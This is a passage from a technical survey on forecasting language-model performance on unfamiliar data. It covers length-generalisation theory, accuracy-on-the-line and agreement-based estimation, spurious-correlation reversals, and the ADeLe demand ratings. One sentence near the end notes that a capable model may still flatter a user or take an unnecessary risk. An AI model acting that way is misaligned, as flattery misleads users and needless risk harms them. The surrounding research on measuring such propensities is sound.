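The theorem concerns an idealised learner. For each length n, the learner chooses a transformer that is correct on every input up to length n/2 and is as simple as possible by a certain measure. If the task has a C-RASP program, then beyond some value of n the chosen transformer is also correct on every input up to length n. The proof doesn't establish how large that value is. It also assumes that the learner knows the right answer for every short input, whereas real training uses a sample and may not find the simplest solution.

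Real transformers still behaved as predicted. Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150, using eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages (sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise). They found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exist for the other four. The models succeeded on the 13 languages with programs and failed on the other four.

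*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that decides whether any given regular language has a C-RASP program, so the answer no longer depends on someone's skill at writing one. The algorithm can separate similar patterns. Transformers should generalize to longer strings made of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", but not to longer strings made of "ab" and "aabb". In the second pattern, "abaab" and "aabba" both contain three a's and two b's, but only "aabba" can continue with another a. To tell them apart, the model must remember what kind of block it is in, which is a form of the flip-flop problem.

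Yang and colleagues tested models on 125 languages with strings of length up to 500, again after training on lengths of at most 50. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths on languages with a program and soon collapsed on the others. A rival theory by Li and Cotterell (2025), which predicted success on a smaller class of languages, fit the results less well. For each language, Yang and colleagues selected the network settings that did best on the longest strings and plotted the best of several runs. The successes therefore show that a well-chosen network can handle longer strings, but not that an average one will. The failures are more convincing because even a wide search found no network that succeeded.

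### Large models, written steps and tools

Those experiments trained small networks from scratch on a single task. Language models have already learned from a vast range of text, and Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) found in *Born a Transformer* that some of the predictions don't hold for them. They prompted Llama and Qwen models with up to 70 billion parameters to copy strings or look up items in them. In theory, finding the token to the left of a given one is as easy as finding the token to the right, but every model was better at finding the one to the right. The models also did badly on some lookups that, in theory, should extend to longer strings. The largest copied strings of up to 50 repeated symbols almost perfectly, even though the theory predicts that this ability should not extend to longer strings.

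The predicted weakness appeared in longer texts, when Veitsman and colleagues asked the models to copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens of random mock Latin. Errors almost always began after a token that was followed by different tokens elsewhere in the paragraph. The theory had predicted where errors would begin, but not how often they would occur. The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on each task separately, with inputs of up to 100 tokens. On inputs of 101 to 200 tokens, its accuracy stayed at 100% on all six tasks that have a C-RASP program and fell on all four that don't.

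The theory is thus better at predicting what a model can learn to do at any length than what it will do when prompted. It may also matter less for models trained on very long inputs, because most user inputs would fall within the lengths seen in training. Veitsman and colleagues leave that question open. The proofs do not cover the position encodings used in many current models, although the experiments suggest similar behaviour.

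Written reasoning changes the forecast because it changes the task, as the parity experiment showed. Researchers disagree about how much it helps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that when a model must track an exact state, such as the values of a program's variables, longer reasoning helps up to a certain depth and does harm beyond it. One error spoils the result. If each step were right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of 1,000 steps would be entirely right only 37% of the time. The paper does not predict this pattern for summaries or conversation. It recommends tools for exact tasks, and Veitsman and colleagues likewise suggest that models copy long strings with a program.

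Researchers now apply C-RASP to more practical tasks. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) uses it to study when a transformer can check whether a plan works. If solving a task would also solve parity or flip-flop, transformers are predicted not to generalise to longer inputs on that task. But the guarantees of success still assume an idealised learner, as *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) makes clear.

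### What would count against these theories

It would count against the probability account if models made many errors, but equally often on probable and improbable answers. This has happened occasionally. For example, answer probability had no significant effect when Anthropic's Claude 3 formed acronyms. A perfect score would not refute the account, so the account becomes harder to test as models improve, although differences in the number of reasoning tokens can still reveal an effect.

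The clearest counterexample to C-RASP's predictions would be an ordinary transformer that learned parity from short strings and solved much longer ones in a single pass, without written steps. Repeated failure on a task that has a C-RASP program would be weaker evidence against them, because the theorem does not specify how long the training examples must be, and a defender could always say they were too short. Success by a different kind of network would not count. For example, *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports better results on parity, copying and addition from a transformer that repeats its layers more times for harder problems. Using these predictions therefore requires knowing a model's architecture and whether it can write out steps or call a tool.

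## Trends across many models that link familiar and unfamiliar data

Researchers can make predictions from a model's objective or architecture only for tasks simple enough to analyse. Another approach, which needs no theory of the task, is to score many models on familiar and unfamiliar data and look for a regular relation between the two scores. If researchers find one, they can use a new model's score on the familiar data to forecast its score on the unfamiliar data.

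### A straight line after a change of scale

Miller and colleagues, whose tumour classifiers performed so differently on slides from a new hospital, found a much more regular pattern on most of the other shifts they studied. They trained over 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each one's ID accuracy against its OOD accuracy. The points lay close to a straight line after a change of scale called the probit transform, written Φ⁻¹. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation, turning 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line in plain percentages would eventually run off the scale. The transform removes the ceiling, and the relation is

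Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

Suppose the slope a is 1 and the intercept b is −0.5. For an ID accuracy of 90%, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28, subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.78, and Φ(0.78) gives an accuracy of about 78% on unfamiliar data. For an ID accuracy of 95%, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.64, subtracting 0.5 leaves 1.14, and Φ(1.14) is about 87%. Halving the error rate on familiar data from 10% to 5% therefore cuts the error rate on unfamiliar data from about 22% to about 13%.

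The fit was often extremely close. In the table, R² is the share of variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

| Training data | Unfamiliar test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos in ten classes) | A rebuilt version of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes from another collection | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test photos with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
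| ImageNet (a larger photo collection) | A rebuilt version of the test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos | Photos from new cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos | Photos from new cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. Theoretical bounds on error after a shift are too loose to explain why models fall so close to the line. Miller and colleagues offer a simplified model in which each class is a Gaussian cloud of points in many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the classes by α and the spread within them by γ, and it also moves the clouds in a random direction. With so many dimensions, that move will almost certainly have little effect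 on any classifier chosen beforehand, so all the classifiers fall near a line with slope α/γ. An adversary who knew the classifiers could choose a direction that hurt some much more than others, and they would no longer fall near one line.

The simplified model also helps explain one of the exceptions. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary random noise to the CIFAR-10 photos, R² was only 0.44. When they gave the noise the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the photos, R² rose to 0.93, as expected from the model. They could not fully explain the results for the tumour-slide classifiers. Heavily altering the training images reduced the variation among these classifiers but did not eliminate it.

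Fitting the line directly requires labelled data from the new setting and several models to test on it. A team that has those labels can test any further model on them, so the line saves little work. Without labels, the team has to assume that a line exists, and even then it can only rank its models, not calculate their accuracy, because it does not know the slope or the intercept.

### Agreement as a substitute for labels

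*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) showed how to estimate the line from unlabelled data. Two classifiers agree on an input if they give the same answer, right or wrong, so measuring agreement requires no labels. For neural networks on many image benchmarks, agreement on new data was close to a linear function of agreement on old data, again after the probit transform. When accuracy also followed a line, the two lines had almost the same slope and intercept. On the satellite images, for example, the slopes were 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement.

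The simplest version of the method has four steps:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled data from the old setting.
2. For every pair of models, measure how often they agree on the old data and on unlabelled data from the new setting.
3. Apply the probit transform to these agreement rates and fit a line. If the points do not lie close to a line, treat any forecast as unreliable.
4. Put each model's old accuracy into the equation of that line to estimate its new accuracy.

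Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of old inputs and 78% of new ones, and another pair agrees on 95% and 87%. The line through these two points has a slope of about 1 and an intercept of about −0.5, as in the earlier example. A model that is 85% accurate on the old data should then be about 70% accurate on the new data. A refined version of the method also uses how often each model agrees with the others on the new data, and needs at least three models.

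The refined version's estimates of accuracy on the satellite images were off by 1.3 percentage points on average. On the tumour slides, where neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line, the average error was 5.5 points, still less than half that of Garg and colleagues' confidence threshold. The method also worked, somewhat less accurately, with saved copies of a single network from different stages of its training, so a developer doesn't have to train dozens of networks.

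No one has a full explanation for the match between the lines, and it is not always exact. On one rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, the slope was 0.77 for accuracy and 0.84 for agreement. For a model with 95% accuracy on the original test, the accuracy line gives 84% on the new one and the agreement line gives 88%. Forecasts for that test set were off by an average of 3.9 percentage points, although the accuracy and agreement data both lay almost perfectly on their lines. A close fit in step 3 therefore does not guarantee an accurate forecast.

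Like other methods that use no new labels, this one would not detect that the shop had shortened its refund period, because the models would agree with one another as often as before.

### Fine-tuned language models

Baek and colleagues mostly used networks trained from scratch, whereas developers usually fine-tune, or further train, a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Fine-tuning is often brief, so several copies of one model may stay similar enough to make the same mistakes on new data. Their agreement then falls too little, and the accuracy forecasts based on it are too high.

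*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Saxena, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of making the copies differ. Each copy got a different order of training examples, a different random tenth of the data, or a different random starting "head", the last layer, which turns the network's activations into an answer. Only random heads reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line.

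Researchers fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and then tested them on questions about Amazon reviews. The average forecasting error was 6.3% of the true score with random heads, 10.3% with shuffled data and 16.2% with different subsets. For a true score of 60, an error of 6.3% is about 3.8 points. The three methods ranked in the same order on passages from Reddit. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, random heads again did best, with an error of 11.7% against about 15% for the other two methods.

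Mixing copies of different base models worked better still. Saxena and colleagues combined models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families, with up to 7 billion parameters, and reduced the error to 3.6% on the Amazon questions and 2.9% on the sentence task, compared with 24.4% and 6.3% for the confidence-threshold method. The threshold method was slightly better on one shift, a new set of Wikipedia passages, where accuracy fell little.

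The method did not give reliable forecasts for models that had not been fine-tuned on the task. This is a serious restriction, because people now mostly use language models by prompting them. Saxena and colleagues also left the study of long written answers for later work. Two correct essays rarely match word for word, so extending the method to such answers would require a new definition of agreement.

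### Shortcuts that bend or reverse the trend

The regular pattern may not hold when models rely on a spurious feature. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models per dataset on images with a majority and a minority group. In one dataset, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors, so relying on the background helped models classify the majority but misled them on the minority. The majority made up 90% of the familiar data and half of the unfamiliar data.

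Plotting accuracy on the majority against accuracy on the minority produced a curve. In part of its range, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority. For example, one model might have 90% accuracy on the majority and 60% on the minority, and another 95% and 50%. The second has higher ID accuracy (90.5% against 87%) but lower OOD accuracy (72.5% against 75%), so choosing by ID accuracy would give the worse model for the new setting.

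The probit transform straightened the curve for datasets in which one group was merely rare, but not for those with a shortcut. To test whether the shortcut was the cause, Liang and colleagues trained models to separate flying things from those that stay on land, using photos of birds, planes, horses and cars. They kept the numbers of flying things, vehicles and photos fixed and changed only the share of vehicles that were planes. The stronger the link between being a vehicle and flying, the more the relation curved.

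Shortcuts also make the agreement method unreliable. Models that all use the background will often give the same wrong answer, so their agreement stays high as their accuracy falls. Liang and colleagues found that agreement consistently overestimated accuracy on the datasets with shortcuts and matched it almost perfectly on the others. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting OOD performance, likewise found that current methods fail on shifts between groups when there is a strong spurious correlation, but not when the groups are simply different categories of object.

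Wrong labels in the training data can weaken or reverse the relation between ID and OOD accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a spurious clue to the answer, and corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that had memorised every training label, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. With clean labels, the relation was positive even though the spurious clue remained. It was also positive, but weaker, among networks that had not fully memorised the corrupted labels, for instance because training stopped early.

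Their explanation is that no relevant feature can account for a wrong label, so a network that memorises one has to use irrelevant details of the example. These details do little harm on familiar data, but a shift that changes many of them at once can change the network's answer. Sanyal and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers. In simulations where some labels were wrong, more training data raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because there were also more wrong labels to memorise. The satellite experiment used an extreme level of corruption, so it shows that a reversal is possible but not how often to expect one.

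### Subgroups behind a good average

Even a strong positive trend can hide a reversal in part of the data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such cases in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. For each benchmark, they trained hundreds or thousands of models and recorded which unfamiliar examples each one got right. They then used an algorithm to look for a subset of these examples, of a given size, on which models with higher ID accuracy did worse. They checked the result on models not used in the search.

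Their strongest case was a set of 71,433 chest X-rays from a new hospital system. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over the whole set but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, or 77% of the total. A trend can reverse in most of the data and still be positive overall, because larger differences between models on the small remainder can outweigh it. For example, if model A scores 70% on three quarters of the examples and 40% on the others, while model B scores 68% and 80%, then B is worse on most of the data but has an overall accuracy of 71% against A's 62.5%.

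For one text benchmark, Salaudeen and colleagues trained 710 language models, from BERT to GPT-2, to detect toxic comments and tested them on comments about other demographic groups. They found a negative correlation, of −0.3 or stronger, on a subset of 25,000 comments, about half the test set. The size of these subsets varied widely between benchmarks. For one set of sketches, the largest subset with a correlation this negative contained only 6% of the images.

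The check on separate models makes it less likely that the algorithm found the reversals by chance while searching through so many subsets. The reversal on the X-rays persisted, in a weaker form, when the separate models had a different type of architecture. The examples that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so the subsets were more than collections of hard examples. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the reversals to spurious features, but the search identifies only examples, not the features the models used.

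This method also does not predict failures in advance, because it needs the correct labels and the results of many models. Salaudeen and colleagues tried selecting the images least similar to the training data instead, which needs no labels, but this did not find the reversals. Descriptions written by other AI models, such as "motion blur" or "extreme weather conditions", did not reliably characterise the subsets either.

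These findings raise doubts about how common straight-line trends are outside benchmarks. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) argues that the lines appear because popular benchmarks lack the shifts that make spurious features harmful. Salaudeen and colleagues make the more limited claim that a positive trend can be an artifact of combining different kinds of examples. On either view, the many close fits in the literature come from shifts that are not a random sample of those a deployed model will encounter.

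### Relations between losses

Researchers who train language models often compare losses instead of accuracies. The loss on a text is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied how the loss on one dataset relates to the loss on another, using more than 6,000 saved copies of models. They fitted a formula from earlier work:

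L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are a model's losses on the two datasets, and E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models with the same training data could reach on them. K and κ are constants estimated from the results. If κ is 1, the relation is a straight line with slope K. For example, if K = 2, E_x = 0.5 and E_y = 0.4, reducing L_x from 0.9 to 0.7 reduces L_y from 1.2 to 0.8.

The formula fitted most models well, though less well early in training. To find out what determines the curve, Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time. Replacing the training text shifted the curve substantially, for example when they swapped a general web collection for one selected for educational content. Even removing duplicates from a collection moved it slightly. Changing how the text was split into tokens had a minor effect, as did replacing a transformer with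 Mamba, a very different kind of network. Model size and training settings made almost no difference to the curve, although they affected how far along it a model got.

If two models have the same training data and similar training losses, they should have similar losses on a new task. Image models also depend on their training data. *LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024) compared 36 models trained on labelled ImageNet photos with 39 trained on images and text. The second group did better on unfamiliar photos than expected from their ImageNet accuracy, so a single line based on that accuracy could not fit both groups. The severity of a model's ImageNet mistakes (taking an ostrich for a lion is worse than taking it for a crane) better predicted how well it did on unfamiliar photos.

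Saxena and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, because their language models were trained on different collections of text but still fell on one accuracy line. The researchers suspect that the collections were too similar to produce separate lines. Another possible explanation is that their models were all fine-tuned on the same task, whereas Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested theirs without such fine-tuning. No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations.

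An accurate forecast of loss may also fail to predict errors. In multiple-choice tests, Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on the right answer alone. If the right answer's probability rises from 5% to 20% while a wrong option stays at 25%, the loss falls sharply but the model still chooses the wrong option. One of their Mamba models never did better than chance on a set of hard science questions, yet its loss followed the formula as closely as on other tests. The relation is most useful to a developer who knows the training data and wants to estimate the effect of further training. Outsiders comparing commercial models usually know neither the data nor the losses.

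### Choosing a model and finding its failures

Suppose the shop has tested five models on its spring emails and has to choose one for December. If earlier models ranked in roughly the same order in spring and December, the model with the highest spring score is a sensible choice. If the shop also knows the slope and intercept of the line relating spring accuracy to December accuracy in previous years, it can estimate the chosen model's December accuracy. Both conclusions assume that this December will differ from spring in much the same way as before, and that the new model falls on the same line as the old ones.

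The estimate becomes less precise as scores approach 100%. A model that gets 990 of 1,000 test questions right has a measured accuracy of 99%, but because of sampling error alone, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 98.2% to 99.5%. With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5, the forecast accuracy on the new data then ranges from about 94% to 98%, which is a threefold difference in the number of errors.

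The line doesn't help identify which emails a model will get wrong, because two models at the same point on it could fail on exactly the same emails or on entirely different ones.

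## Predicting success on new tasks from results on old benchmarks

An average score doesn't show which items a model will get wrong, because it contains no information about individual items. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American students. A forecast based only on that score gives every question the same 79.8% chance of being answered correctly, so its AUROC is 0.5.

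An assessor is a separate predictor, trained on a model's past successes and failures, that estimates whether the model will succeed on a given item. The assessors discussed here use only the question, so they can predict the result before the model answers, unlike methods that use the model's own confidence. In one early study, a small language model learned to predict a larger model's mistakes and caught nearly half of them. But most assessors learned from text features that were hard to interpret, and they did poorly on unfamiliar tasks.

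### Rating what each question demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025; a different team from the one behind RASP-L) tried to solve this problem by describing every question in the same general terms. Their collection, ADeLe, contains 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated each item from 0 to 5 on 18 scales, using a written description and three example questions for each level.

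Eleven scales cover skills such as logical reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two, volume and atypicality, cover things that can make a question harder without requiring more skill. Volume is the time a competent person would need to answer, so a question with ten easy sums has a higher volume than a question with one, but requires the same level of quantitative reasoning. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the question has already appeared online or in a textbook. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

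The levels are meant to be comparable across scales. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 can answer a level 3 question, and about one in 10,000 can answer a level 5 question. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to the stages of education from elementary school to graduate study.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the authors rated 50 items per scale and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good. Some ratings were far off. For a question about the results of fertilisation, GPT-4o rated the demand for knowledge of applied sciences at 4, while the humans rated it at 0.

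The choice of items probably makes prediction easier than in ordinary use. Zhou and colleagues included only questions with a definite right answer that a language model could check, and removed those that GPT-4o judged most ambiguous. The collection is also uneven, since about a third of the questions come from a single benchmark of academic subjects, MMLU-Pro, according to the item counts in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*.

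### From demands to a forecast

A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it for natural-science knowledge, for example, Zhou and colleagues group questions by the level they require on that scale, leaving out any that require a higher level on another scale. They calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results. The curve for Meta's Llama-3.1-405B crosses 50% at level 4.3.

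A model's average score changes with the mix of questions, but in principle its ability does not. Llama was right on 62% of the questions used for that curve. Repeating the level-5 questions many times would push its average below 40% without moving the curve. Demand levels can also explain large score differences between benchmarks. One of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models scored 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, and 13.3% on the hard half. In the supplement to the April 2026 *Nature* version of the study, Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to a shift from level 3 to level 4 in reasoning demands, close to the limit of this model's ability. They also concede that their way of selecting questions makes the curves depend on which demands tend to occur together in the collection. An ability estimate therefore still depends partly on the benchmarks used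 to produce it.

The following table uses their ratings of a real question about a 58-year-old man. The model is imaginary and has an ability of 4 on every scale. We assume that a model with ability a has a 1/(1 + e^−(a−d)) chance of meeting a demand of d.

| Demand | Scales | Chance of meeting each demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Learning and abstraction, modelling other minds, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge, social sciences | 98% |
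| 1 | Verbal expression, knowing what one does not know | 95% |
| 2 | Attention, finding relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, formal sciences, volume | 88% |
| 3 | Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, atypicality | 73% |
| 4 | Natural sciences | 50% |
| 5 | Applied sciences, including medicine | 27% |

The profile suggests that if the model fails, the most likely reason is a lack of medical knowledge. To turn the 18 chances into one forecast, the supplement proposes a formula that also includes the chance of a lucky guess, which is zero if the question is open-ended. The version that ranked questions best takes the fourth root of each of the 19 values, averages them and raises the result to the fourth power. Here that gives 0.66. If the question required only level 2 in applied sciences, the result would be 0.70. Removing the most serious obstacle hardly changes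 the forecast because the many easy demands already keep the average high. The formula had an AUROC of about 0.76 across the whole collection, so it ranks questions reasonably well, but its outputs are not reliable as probabilities.

A trained assessor can learn how the demands combine. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the 19 numbers and the model's results. The forest could learn, for instance, that the model usually fails when a question requires level 5 in medicine, even if the question is otherwise easy.

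### Why random splits flatter a predictor

Zhou and colleagues compared this assessor with two that work from the text of the question. One is a random forest that uses the average of the question's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar uses. The other is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to predict success. They used all three to predict the success of 15 language models, from older systems to OpenAI's o1, and divided the data in three ways. The first split the questions at random, so each benchmark appeared in both training and testing. The second withheld whole tasks from training, and the third withheld whole benchmarks.

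| Assessor | AUROC, random split | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

These figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. The *Nature* supplement gives almost identical figures for the demand ratings (0.838, 0.811 and 0.747).

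With a random split, the fine-tuned model predicts success as well as the demand ratings do. But a predictor can do well on such a split just by recognising which benchmark a question comes from. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right on one benchmark and 30 of 100 on another. A predictor that assigns a 90% chance to every question in the first benchmark and 30% to every question in the second has an AUROC of about 0.81, although it can't distinguish between questions from the same benchmark. On a third benchmark, it would have no basis for a forecast.

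Word embeddings seem well suited to this kind of recognition, since a chemistry benchmark and a logic benchmark use different words. That would explain why this assessor did worse than guessing on new benchmarks. Its AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.852 with a random split and 0.398 with whole benchmarks withheld. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the assessor tended to score GPT-4o's failures higher than its successes. This may be because withholding a hard benchmark leaves easier ones in the training data, so the assessor overestimates GPT-4o's chance of success on the withheld questions.

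Even the 0.747 result may overstate how well the demand ratings predict failures within a new benchmark. If questions from several withheld benchmarks are scored together, an assessor still scores higher by telling a hard benchmark from an easy one, which doesn't help a user who has only one kind of task.

The demand ratings also gave better-calibrated probabilities. Zhou and colleagues sorted the predictions into ten bands and measured the average gap between the predicted and actual success rates. On new benchmarks, the gap was about 4 percentage points for the demand ratings and 12 for the fine-tuned Llama. The demand ratings may therefore be useful for estimating a model's average accuracy on a new set of questions, even if predictions for single questions are often wrong. But overestimates on one benchmark can cancel underestimates on another, so the error for any single benchmark may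 be larger than 4 points.

Publicity for the method is less precise about these distinctions. Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, reports in *ADeLe* about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure closely matches the two models' AUROCs of 0.882 and 0.870, but those come from random splits, and AUROC is not a percentage of correct predictions. When whole benchmarks are withheld, the AUROCs are 0.826 and 0.818. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) goes further, describing the method as predicting performance on any task.

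### What might explain the decline

The drop on new benchmarks was much larger for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, random split | AUROC, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.882 | 0.826 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 68% | 0.870 | 0.818 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (reasoning) | 70% | 0.828 | 0.691 |
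| OpenAI o1 (reasoning) | 84% | 0.853 | 0.710 |

Zhou and colleagues give two reasons why prediction gets worse. The first is that 20 benchmarks cover only some of the possible combinations of demands, so a new benchmark often contains combinations absent from the assessor's training data. They hypothesise that better coverage could make predictions on new benchmarks as good as those on familiar ones. The second is that the collection has too few extremely hard questions to challenge the best models.

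The second reason does not explain why predictions are worse for reasoning models. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fails about as often as GPT-4o, so its assessor has about as many failures to learn from. But that assessor's AUROC fell by 0.14, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o's. The assessor for o1 also did well on the random split, which uses the same 16,108 questions, despite the shortage of hard ones. Reasoning models' failures may depend more on things that the 19 numbers don't measure, or they may be concentrated in a few benchmarks.

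The first reason is harder to test. If coverage were the whole problem, questions with the same demand ratings would be equally hard for a model whichever benchmark they came from. Alternatively, the relation between ratings and success may change from one benchmark to another, for example because two benchmarks with the same ratings differ in some way that the scales do not measure. This would be concept shift, with the ratings as the input, and adding more combinations of demands would not remove it. Comparing success rates on closely matched questions from different benchmarks would help distinguish the two explanations.

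Some results in the supplement suggest that coverage is not the only problem. Zhou and colleagues found that adding more scales to the assessor soon stopped helping on unfamiliar data, and they suggest that the most useful scales may differ between benchmarks. An assessor with just six of the 19 numbers had an AUROC of 0.811 with a random split and 0.742 on new benchmarks. Adding the other 13 numbers raised the AUROC by about 0.03 with the random split but by only 0.005 on new benchmarks. The same pattern would be expected if the assessor had too few benchmarks to learn how the extra scales matter, so coverage could still be the only problem.

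Zhou and colleagues also trained an even simpler assessor, which did surprisingly well using only GPT-4o's rating of each question's general difficulty from 1 to 5. Its AUROC was 0.729 with a random split, 0.704 on new tasks and 0.699 on new benchmarks. The advantage of the full set of ratings shrank from 0.11 with the random split to 0.05 on new benchmarks. A rough sense of how hard a question is seems to account for much of what carries over to a new benchmark. The detailed scales still help, and unlike a single rating, they suggest why a model might fail.

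The choice of GPT-4o as the rater matters less. When DeepSeek-V3, another large model, did the rating, the AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.739. Some errors would remain even with perfect ratings, because a model can answer two wordings of a question differently even when their demands are the same, and many models give different answers when asked the same question twice.

### Capabilities inferred from many models

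An older approach infers abilities from the results of many models, without rating the questions. It comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. The simplest version gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty. The same S-shaped function as in the worked example converts the difference between them into a chance of success. With an ability of 2 and a difficulty of 1, the chance is 73%. The method estimates difficulties from which test-takers got which questions right, so it cannot make a forecast for a question that nobody has attempted.

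Other researchers looked for a few underlying capabilities that could account for models' average scores on many benchmarks. According to Zhou and colleagues, Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, whereas Ilić and Gignac soon afterwards found a single general factor. The most likely reason is that the two teams studied different sets of models. Adding new models can change these estimates, whereas ADeLe estimates each model's abilities from that model's results alone.

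In 2024, Ruan and colleagues introduced "observational scaling laws", which relate these hidden capabilities to the computing power used in training. The relation is log-linear, so each tenfold increase in computing power raises a capability by about the same amount, for example from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 3. Researchers can use this relation to estimate how a larger model from a known family will score on a benchmark already run on other models. The method does not predict scores on a new benchmark or identify which questions the model will get wrong.

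Regularities across many models' results can also reduce the testing a new model needs. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) credits Ye and colleagues with proposing in 2023 to cut down BIG-bench, a very large collection of tasks, because many benchmark items are redundant. tinyBenchmarks then used the results of 319 models to choose small sets of questions for estimating a new model's full score, with a typical error of about 2 percentage points. This method can't be applied to a new benchmark until many models have been tested on that benchmark.

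Scales++ avoids this requirement by choosing questions with the ADeLe ratings. It groups questions with similar demands, tests a model on one question from each group and estimates the full score from the results. Bean and colleagues tried this on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, with six models that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. With 1% of the questions, the average error was 3.5 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for a random sample. With 2%, the errors were 2.9 and 3.2, a difference that could be due to chance. These results show that the ratings are still of some use for models much newer than those in the original study, even on questions that the rating model could not answer itself. But Scales++ needs the model's answers to some of the new questions, and it estimates only the total score. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) addresses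 the harder problem of predicting a benchmark score from a written description of the benchmark.

### Stronger models and longer tasks

The strongest model in the original ADeLe experiments, o1 from December 2024, answered 84% of the questions correctly, and the best models succeeded fairly often even at level 5, the top of the scale. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. If a model failed on only 1% of the collection, its assessor would have about 160 failures to train on, spread over 20 benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues propose extending the scales to level 10 and adding harder questions.

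The scales also describe the abilities a model needs rather than its tendencies. A model with all the required knowledge may still flatter a user or take an unnecessary risk. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues for measuring such propensities as well.

Success is also harder to predict on tasks in which a model acts over many steps. Zhou and colleagues note that few of their benchmarks require interaction or decisions that adapt to events. A rater can assess the difficulty of a fixed exam question before the model answers it. But when a model repairs a large program, its early mistakes can make the rest of the task harder, and a rating of the original request would not include that added difficulty.

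## Altered and newly written versions of existing tests

Forecasts based on old benchmarks assume that the old scores measure skill, but a model's training data may have included the test questions or close copies of them. This is called test contamination, and it is hard to rule out because most benchmarks are public and developers collect much of their training text from the web. Researchers therefore build shift tests, which differ from the standard test in a known way, and keep them out of training.

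The table shows an invented school problem and four ways of changing it.

| Version | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
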